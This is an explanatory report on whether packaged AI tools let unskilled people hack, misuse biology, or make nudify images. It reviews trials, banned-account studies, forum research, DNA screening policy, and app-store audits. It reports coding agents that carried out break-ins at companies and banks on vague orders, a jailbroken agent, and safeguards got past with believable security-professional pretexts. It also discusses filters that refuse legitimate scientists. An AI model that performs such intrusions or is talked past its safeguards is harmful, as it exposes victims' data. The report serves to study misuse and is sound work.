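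No novices took part in the follow-up, despite its title. The researchers knew what a solved challenge looked like, could tell a stuck program from a slow one, and had Claude Code installed and working. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people would find installing it daunting, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain the steps. A novice might also give up too early or believe an agent that wrongly reported success.

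The targets were also easier than many real ones. Nobody was monitoring them, so the agent could try one approach after another without any response. One model also built on progress a different model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders and point out that AI may be helping defenders as well. They still consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can attack many unpatched systems now or very soon. This is plausible for unmonitored systems with known flaws, but assuming the same about a company that monitors its network is a much bigger step.

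### The accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched the activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

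The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. More users, including some with low or middling skill, were asking for help inside networks they had already entered. This remained uncommon over the whole year, however. 69% of the accounts used Claude to build attack tools, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

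The rise may partly reflect how Anthropic chose the accounts. It banned more than these 832, and Guru and colleagues selected the ones with enough detail to classify. They say better detection may have contributed to the increase. A high score means that the activity was worrying, not that an attack worked, so someone who builds working malware but never uses it can still score highly.

Users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, even though scores rose.

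Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that dangerous users no longer need to be skilled. That may be right, but errors in judging skill would also weaken the correlation. Anthropic has to infer a user's ability from conversations in which the model does much of the work, so it could easily mistake some of the model's competence for the user's. Using a wide range of techniques doesn't prove much either, since a person running a ready-made kit in 2015 was also using techniques they didn't understand.

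Risk scores did not differ measurably between people who used the chat window, the coding agent or a direct connection to the model. Packaging could still increase misuse, because the comparison covered only accounts that Anthropic had banned. If an agent enabled ten times as many people to start hacking, and each became as dangerous as a typical banned chatbot user, the average scores would be the same and the comparison would miss the increase.

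Of the accounts, 80% misused Claude Code. To judge whether it attracts offenders, we would need to know what share of all Claude users, or of all hackers, had it. The figure does show that by early 2026 hundreds of people were using a packaged agent for crime, or trying to.

The highest-scoring user in the study, a group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, was also not a novice. It received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, though dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. According to Guru and colleagues, the difference was that the group had built its own system around Claude Code to carry out many stages of the attack in sequence. The group had the skill to do this packaging itself, but someone who bought such a system ready-made could skip that work.

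### What forum members do with AI

Criminal forums are the obvious place to look for unskilled hackers. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from underground sites for discussions of AI. They analysed 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers read about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

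The research found plenty of interest in AI and few signs that it had made hacking easier for beginners. People who could already program said it saved time on routine work, usually in their day jobs or hobby projects. Several warned that a user who doesn't understand code can't tell which part is broken or explain the problem to the chatbot. When someone posted malicious code they had written with AI, more experienced members often made fun of it.

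Low-skilled members of these communities mostly kept using other people's scripts, a sensible choice because such scripts are cheap or free and already tested. At the end of 2025, AI generally didn't improve on them. It did better at things the communities already did in bulk, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money or running fake social media accounts.

Hughes and colleagues also tried using a language model to find threads in which someone described overcoming a barrier with AI. It labelled 106 threads, or 0.1% of the total, but the researchers found that the model got this kind of label wrong almost every time. The study's conclusions are based on the researchers' own reading.

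Success might go unreported, since an offender with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that these forums normally produce guides, tools and paid services around anything that works, and that they found hardly any for AI-assisted hacking. This argument is strong for specialised tools but weaker for general coding agents, because there is little to sell when the buyer can get the whole product from a mainstream company. Forum members who asked for automated web bots were often told to use the ordinary AI products.

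The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* tells industry "don't panic yet". It expresses more concern about companies and members of the public adopting badly secured AI systems, which criminals could then attack with little effort or skill.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

From 2023, sellers on the forums advertised chatbots made for crime. They claimed to have removed the safeguards and, in many cases, to have trained the model on hacking material. Security companies and the press covered these products heavily, but Hughes and colleagues found much less evidence of substantial use. Most of the discussion was requests for free access, speculation about the future and complaints that the chatbot couldn't produce working code without expert help.

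Often these products had little technology of their own. After one well-known example closed, people who said they had developed it wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", that it ran on an open-weight model anyone could use, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better. Lin and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Hughes and colleagues summarise, examined 212 criminal AI services and traced them to only eight underlying systems. Not all the services were frauds, since some could produce basic attack code and phishing messages.

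These chatbots are a useful test of packaging because users no longer had to find and set up an uncensored model or work out a jailbreak. That work evidently wasn't what had been stopping beginners, who still had to get the code working and find a use for it. Nudify apps had much more effect because they produced a finished picture.

From early 2024, forum members discussed the criminal chatbots less and turned to jailbreaking mainstream models or reselling accounts for them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some hackers seem to use companies' compromised AI accounts instead of paying for their own. A stolen account gives a criminal a far better model than the early criminal chatbots offered, in a product that a legitimate company has worked to make easy to use.

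### Break-ins with agents in 2026

The forum study ended in December 2025, and RAND tested agents using models from April 2026. Both findings could be correct if coding agents became good enough for beginners between those dates. If so, investigators should have found cases of unskilled people breaking into real companies since then.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports on an investigation by the research group OALABS, published in June. The attacker had put copies of two coding agents on someone else's server. The server's owner found them and passed the files to OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 sessions. In many sessions, the attacker gave vague orders of a few words, and Claude worked out what to do and did it. The sessions document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

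These logs are much better evidence than a forum post because they record what the person typed and what the agent did. It is hard to conclude from them that the attacker supplied the expertise. He also carelessly exposed his identity by asking Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name and location, and later revealing his home internet address. OALABS believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

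A similar case came to light in November. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* describes research by the security company SOCRadar into a French speaker with little technical skill who used an AI agent to target more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls over nine days. The researchers found his instructions on an unprotected server, together with 10 GB of stolen data. The agent did the technical work, but he still typed 1,801 orders in misspelled French, about 200 a day. The agent sent its model 5,779 requests, about three for each order.

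The alleged ringleader in South Korea's best-known case had no formal training in computing, but he was hardly a novice. In October, Seoul police announced the arrest of seven people over break-ins at about 90 organisations. *Hackers Steal 8.2M Records From 90 South Korean Organizations* (Ticong, 2026) reports the theft of 8.2 million records. According to *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, the 32-year-old had studied arts and sport and told police that he learned hacking from YouTube and blogs. He had also carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022.

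A coding agent and an automated security-testing system appear to have greatly increased how often one experienced hacker broke into organisations. He began in September 2025 and got into about 30 organisations over the next year. After he started using the tools at the end of August 2026, he got into 60 in 44 days. His rate rose from about 2.5 a month to about 41, a 16-fold increase.

Comparing one person before and after a change of tools is informative because his background stayed the same. However, he adopted two tools at once, had another year's practice and may have spent more time hacking. Police may also have found recent break-ins easier to trace than old ones. Even if the true increase was only fivefold, it would be large. But it is an increase in output per person, and does not show whether someone without his experience could have done the same.

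Other reports from these months leave the hacker's skill unclear. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) describes a hacker whose agents allegedly broke into more than 100 companies' websites for about $5,000. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) identifies the hacker only as a Chinese speaker. Its title suggests that the attacks took skill, but that skill could have been the hacker's or the agents'. In July, Al Watan's *مراهق ياباني يستغل ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Japanese police had arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of attacking an anime streaming service with a program he built with ChatGPT's help. Teenagers carried out such attacks long before ChatGPT, so his age doesn't show that he needed it.

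Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, covers a wave of suspected agent attacks in South Korea in early October. The article does not identify the attackers. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, which helps explain why such attacks might succeed. The undefended targets in RAND's test may therefore have been more realistic than they sound.

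The cases support the view that something changed in 2026. At least two people with little skill used agents to do what forum members in 2025 said AI could not do for beginners. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because many of the accounts Anthropic banned were active while the forums still showed little sign of such work.

### Whom each source can see

Nobody has a representative sample of hackers. Hughes and colleagues read open forums, which anyone can join, and could not see private groups or people who never post. Anthropic sees only the people it catches misusing its own models. A few hundred serious offenders could therefore appear in Anthropic's data and be almost absent from the forums.

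The 2026 cases have a different bias. Researchers recovered the logs in the OALABS and SOCRadar cases because the attackers made basic mistakes. Careful, experienced hackers make fewer such mistakes, so recovered logs probably overrepresent unskilled people. They also overrepresent successes, because a beginner who gave up quickly is unlikely to have left files on someone else's server. These cases prove that an unskilled person can succeed with an agent, but they don't show how often that happens.

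*Keep going bro youve got this*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, draws on a larger collection of logs, left behind by both beginners and skilled hackers using several AI coding tools. Beginners could build malicious programs that technically worked, but the programs had limited functions and the beginners had little ability to improve or repair them. Skilled users got much more out of AI, including a supply of previously unknown software flaws. This matches the view of the forum members who said that AI helps those who already know what they are doing.

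Cisco Talos also describes people who fit neither group. One ran a bulk email operation and knew that business well but was a weak programmer. He told the AI what he wanted and left it to build and run the system. The system more or less worked, but the AI spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced. Another, a French speaker, was an average programmer at best but had experience of running intrusions. Axios reports that his AI-built system scanned 9,180 machines and took data from 54 (0.6%) of them.

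A single scale from novice to expert describes this kind of user poorly. AI seems to have helped them most where they lacked one skill and had the others. This may be why studies disagree about whether beginners or experts gain more, since the same person can be a beginner at programming and an expert at everything else the crime requires.

The sources also disagree about safeguards. Forum members complained that from late 2024 jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards were a real obstacle. Cisco Talos found that they gave little protection, and in the OALABS case Claude recorded only nine policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. These findings may concern different ways of getting past safeguards. A general jailbreak, which makes a model answer anything, is valuable, but companies notice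 it easily and it soon stops working. A hacker with one task in mind needs only a believable reason for it, and can give the same reasons that security professionals give every day.

Stricter refusals therefore have a downside. OALABS argues that they would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could turn to older or less restricted models. The RAND participants' experience suggests that stricter refusals would also hinder beginners, though in practice determined beginners can evidently get past them.

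### From a break-in to a crime that pays

Someone with an agent that can break into a company still needs a reason to do so and a way to profit from it. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill was already a small part of most computer crime, because offenders could buy or copy what they needed from services that sell crime ready-made. The harder work is dealing with customers, keeping systems running and turning stolen data into money. If so, a tool that removes the technical barrier could leave the amount of profitable crime almost unchanged.

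The OALABS case is consistent with this. After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report that estimated what the data might be worth. Most of the refusals came when the attacker asked how to make money from the data. He eventually got a list of suggestions, but the logs contain no sign that he earned anything. The Seoul group got further and demanded a total of 360 million won from 38 organisations, an average of about 9.5 million won each, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The group had seven members and a leader with professional experience.

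Profit is a poor measure of harm, however. The 14 companies and their customers lost control of their data whether or not the attacker found a buyer. A bored teenager or somebody with a grudge may only want to break in, and an agent removes much more of the work for them than for an attacker who also has to sell the data.

The social side of hacking, which even a perfect automated teacher would not replace, may also have kept AI use low on the forums. According to Hughes and colleagues, newcomers go there to meet people and earn respect as well as to get information. Many looked down on AI as a lazy shortcut, and some worried that it would erode the skills they were proud of. Even the criminal chatbots seem to have served partly as a shared topic of conversation.

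This explains why existing forum members might be slow to change. It applies less to people who only want a particular company's data and have no wish to become hackers. If packaged agents do bring in new offenders, those offenders are likely to be people like this, and forum studies would tend to miss them, just as they miss successful users of nudify apps.

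## Biology: advice on a screen and work in a laboratory

A coding agent could complete RAND's hacking challenges because every step took place on a computer. Misusing biology also takes work in a laboratory, which a chatbot can describe but not carry out. In 2025, AI did not clearly help novices in the largest trial of this laboratory work, although it helped them a great deal with biology tasks on a computer.

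### What a chatbot can supply

A chatbot can explain a scientific paper in plain language, turn a goal into a plan and suggest why an experiment failed. It can't provide materials, equipment or manual skill. Much of a biologist's skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down.

Researchers disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* likens biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing repeatedly. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds that written instructions reflect the laboratory that produced them, so users elsewhere have to adapt them to their own equipment and conditions. By contrast, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that scientists overestimate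 both their own abilities and the difficulty of putting what they know into words.

Early experiments on uplift were too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 planning exercise with 15 teams, which found no significant uplift, and two practical studies from 2025 with eight and ten participants.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

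Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they were probably better prepared than the average member of the public.

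The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals and safety training but no instructions. Active Site randomly assigned them to two groups: 76 had ordinary internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Active Site switched off the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the filters can't explain a poor result. The staff who judged the work did not know which group had produced it.

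Three core tasks using harmless materials stood in for the more dangerous work of making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the result is compatible with a rate between about 2% and 17% with AI.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

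Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, even though Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which makes significance easier to reach. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

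The cell task is also evidence against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge. It requires steady, careful technique that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it by themselves. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show manual technique.

### Large gains on a computer

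*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Scale AI and by SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most of them did a single longer task, either with AI or without it.

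| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| **Novices** | 153 | 57 |
| **Work** | Practical tasks over eight weeks | Questions and coding tasks lasting up to 13 hours |
| **Result without AI** | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| **Result with AI** | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| **Ratio (95% range)** | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |

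Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, which is closer to a 3.4-fold increase. The gain is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but novices with AI also got most of these problems wrong.

The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the result doesn't show that AI turns a novice into an expert.

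The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one set, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices with AI scored 42.2%. The novices therefore didn't get the full benefit of the model's ability, and may not have known what to ask or which answers to trust. A product that supplied the right questions could increase uplift without a better model. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in the laboratory, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. However, those who did were no more likely to succeed at the cell task.

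### How both results can be right

Zhang and colleagues scored people's answers, while Hong and colleagues tested what people had made. Someone can get much better at answering questions about an experiment and still fail to carry it out. Similarly, a tool that makes one step much easier adds little if the remaining steps stop nearly everyone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing such uplift figures directly and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

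AI also seems to help most when the hard part is finding the right information. In the one set of problems where AI did not help, Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper. They think this removed the search that AI would otherwise have shortened. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

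SecureBio and RAND re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, focusing on one task that required some planning on a computer before the practical work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that many participants had planned the task wrongly, often after bad advice from a model, so the practical work was not their only difficulty even with AI help.

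Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

This makes the practical work look easier. The 12 successes are 21% of 56, but 41% of the 29 people who planned correctly. If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the practical work. Even so, over half of the people with a workable plan failed, so planning and practical skill both held people back.

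Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes they identified and handle badly worded questions better. This finding suits SecureBio, which had already argued that tacit knowledge matters less than many biologists think. But the counts come from notebooks kept during the trial, and they explain why the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked but not at the completion of this task.

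### Design software without the expert

Besides chatbots, AI tools in biology include biological design tools, which are models that work with DNA or proteins. Some can propose a protein that does not exist in nature. These tools have usually needed an expert to install the software, prepare the data, choose the settings and recognise a useless result. Packaging shifts some of that work to a chat assistant, which can select a tool, run it and explain the results.

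Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time* describes Biomni, an assistant that Stanford researchers developed because specialised tools and data had multiplied faster than scientists could use them. Hong and colleagues cite Biomni's commercial version as an example of newer products that make fewer errors when analysing genetic sequences and writing laboratory plans.

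The best evidence on novices comes from a coding task in Zhang and colleagues' study. Participants scored 78% on it with AI and 17% without, the largest gap in the study. They could already program, so the result shows AI replacing knowledge of biology in people with computing skills, but not what someone without biology knowledge or computing skills could do.

A protein design is a less complete product than a fake photograph. Somebody has to make the protein, test it and usually try again, because a design that looks good on a computer may not work. Packaged design software may therefore help a trained biologist who lacks computing skills more than it helps a complete beginner.

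Some researchers want to limit what these specialised models can learn. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports a proposal to keep most biological data open and protect only the narrow band of data that would materially increase the potential for misuse. Restricting data has an advantage over putting a filter in the finished product, because repackaging a model can't add knowledge it never had. However, restrictions do nothing about data that are already public.

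### Agents and automated laboratories

Agents can already do some of the thinking between experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics and asked each to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier results but rarely chose the right next experiment. The study graded them against what the laboratory had actually decided, so some choices marked wrong may have been reasonable.

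A one-sentence hint showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced scientist can supply such a hint, but a novice doesn't know which one to give. That favours experts for now, though a company could build the hints into its product.

Everyday laboratory evidence is also harder to interpret than an exam question. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks because real work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that its recent models have improved from one to the next but still have weaknesses. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

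Automated laboratories could lower the skill needed for misuse more than a better chatbot would. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the physical work. The service supplies the equipment and manual skill, much as a website spares users from having to run an image model at home. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) warns that combining capable models with remote laboratories makes sophisticated experiments easier for non-experts, and that current biosecurity policy does not address this combination.

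A cloud laboratory also has an operator who can refuse a customer. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* discusses proposals for these companies to verify their customers' identities and form a security consortium, as DNA suppliers have done. The robots also still need human help, which Sisson (2026) describes in the title *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

### Acting before there is proof

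Developers have often tested their own models by asking people to write plans, because this is faster and safer than laboratory work. *Threshold Exceedance* reports uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Both were chatbots from the same company, so the difference is more likely to reflect the models, or chance, than the packaging.

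A more recent assessment, the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison is useful only for judging whether Beam adds to what people can already get. Both models could help a lot, so it can't show that Beam is safe. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

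The Active Site trial should reduce concern about the chatbots of mid-2025. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median predictions of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

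The same people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. If a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they would raise it to 0.7%.

These numbers are only opinions, and they include laboratory accidents. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. But a small probability can still matter. If each such outbreak killed 100,000 people, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths in a year, even though an outbreak would remain very unlikely.

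A trial also measures how typical participants perform, but the danger may come from an exceptional person. Results from 77 people can't show what the most capable or persistent person in 10,000 would achieve with AI and more than eight weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, and that insiders can bypass some of the checks that stop a lone outsider. Small gains for people like these could matter more than large gains for beginners.

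Models change faster than researchers can run such trials. One of the organisers wrote on the website of METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. The forecasters expected little change, predicting 7% success with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

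METR argues in its post that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since safeguards also take months to develop and test. This caution can hinder legitimate scientists, because a badly tuned filter refuses their requests. Waiting for proof is much riskier with an open-weight model, because the developer can't tighten the filter on copies that people have already downloaded.

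### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many biological projects depend on DNA made to order, so the companies that make it are a physical chokepoint. They can refuse an order no matter which AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model on a home computer.

The supplier's software compares the ordered sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is. If the software finds a match, the supplier needs to examine the order more closely, but the customer may have a good reason for it, such as vaccine research. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, official guidance from the US health department, also recommends that everyone involved keep records when such material is transferred.

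American companies began screening voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice back to 2002, when scientists showed they could build a virus chemically. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) describes a common industry protocol and several free screening programs. Cost is therefore a modest obstacle, but careful screening still takes time, and a company that does it may lose customers to less careful competitors.

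On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

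The policy's main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A person with harmful intentions is unlikely to be spending a federal grant, so the policy's value depends partly on whether certified suppliers also screen all their other customers, which NTI points out they are not required to do.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use and that DNA screening is only one of many necessary measures. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness,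 which would help against natural outbreaks too.

It is hard to tell how well screening works now. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund the Active Site trial. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They do not measure current coverage.

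They also don't want buyers to know which suppliers might let an order through. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of suppliers screen orders and that screening catches 90% of dangerous ones. Screening would stop a buyer who picked a supplier at random 72% of the time, but it would never stop a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen. Publishing results for each company would help outsiders judge the system, but it would also help buyers find the suppliers that don't screen.

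Screening software has to keep up with design software as well. Microsoft describes a project in which researchers showed that AI-designed versions of toxic proteins could get past existing checks, and then helped strengthen those checks. Google DeepMind has developed a proof of concept for a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents the mark as a way to help suppliers judge an order. It would help only with designs from tools that include it. Under the new policy, NIST is due to test screening software and suppliers, and these tests could provide the regular evidence that has been missing.

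*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses screening initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that American rules could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, because they want access to American customers.

That would require a law covering the whole American market. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require the Commerce Department to issue regulations that make DNA synthesis more secure. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests.

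Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of DNA companies. The AI companies have an interest in screening, since a check at the DNA supplier costs them nothing and may ease pressure for tighter limits on their models. The Senate bill and a similar House bill were still pending in mid-November. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

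## App stores, search engines and advertising

Most people get their phone apps from Apple's or Google's store, so the two companies can restrict which apps reach them. Search engines and advertising platforms bring customers to nudify apps and websites. Apple and Google ban nudify apps, and Facebook's owner, Meta, bans ads for them, but in 2026 outside researchers kept finding the apps in the stores and the ads on Meta's platforms.

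### How an app reaches a phone

Developers need an account with an app store to sell apps there. If the store finds a nudify app, it can close the developer's account, but the same people may return under another company's name.

The developer then submits the app for review. This is the store's best chance to catch a nudify app, since a reviewer can upload a test picture and see whether the app will undress the person in it. But the reviewer sees only how the app works that day. The developer also describes the app's content, and that description determines the age rating that parental controls rely on.

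Customers find an app by searching the store, following the store's suggestions or tapping an ad there. The store controls all three, so it can block a search term, drop the app from the results or refuse the app's ads. Customers usually pay through the store too, and Apple and Google keep up to 30% of each payment. If a store refused to process those payments, the app would still run but would lose its easiest source of income.

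ISD points out that the stores' payment systems also help fund nudify bots on Telegram, because people can buy Telegram's in-app currency, Stars, through Apple and Google. Removing nudify apps does not stop those sales, and a ban on selling Stars would affect everyone who spends them on something else.

### Counting the apps

The Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates large technology companies, audited Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026. It searched for apps, installed them and uploaded AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. It then asked each app to undress the woman or put her face on a naked body. The results are in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (January), *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (April) and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (October).

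| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accounts** | Not specified | New accounts with no history | Four accounts for a 13-year-old boy, two with parental controls |
| **Search terms** | Terms such as "nudify", plus a list of apps from CNBC | 7 | 14 |
| **Results tested** | Dozens of top results | First 10 per term | First 15 per term |
| **Nudify apps found** | 55 on Google's store, 47 on Apple's | 20 on Google's, 18 on Apple's | 135 in total |
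| **Lifetime downloads** | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| **Lifetime revenue** | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

Of the 64 different apps the group found in January, 38 were in both stores. The later counts don't show how fast the supply grew, because the searches changed. In April the group could test at most 140 search results (seven terms, ten results each, two stores). In October it could test up to 285, even with some terms blocked, and many of the terms were broader.

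The counts could be too high, because in January the group included apps that would only put a woman in a bikini and others that it judged by the sexual templates on their home screens without testing them. They could also be too low, because in January and April the group used only free features and could have missed apps that undress people only for paying customers.

In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), of Cornell and Georgetown universities, searched both stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They tested the 155 that worked and let the user supply both the face picture and the body picture, paying for access where they had to. They gave each app four pairs of AI-generated pictures, which covered men and women with lighter and darker skin.

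Of the apps, 109 (70%) put the clothed person's face on the naked body in all four tests. Thirty refused every time, and 16 refused only some of the image pairs. In eight of those 16, the filter failed only on people with darker skin, so a reviewer who tried only one pair could easily have passed an unsafe app.

Of the 109 unsafe apps, 61 charged users before they could swap faces. An audit limited to free features would have missed more than half of them. The face-swap apps are a little harder to misuse than a dedicated nudify app because the user has to find a suitable nude picture first.

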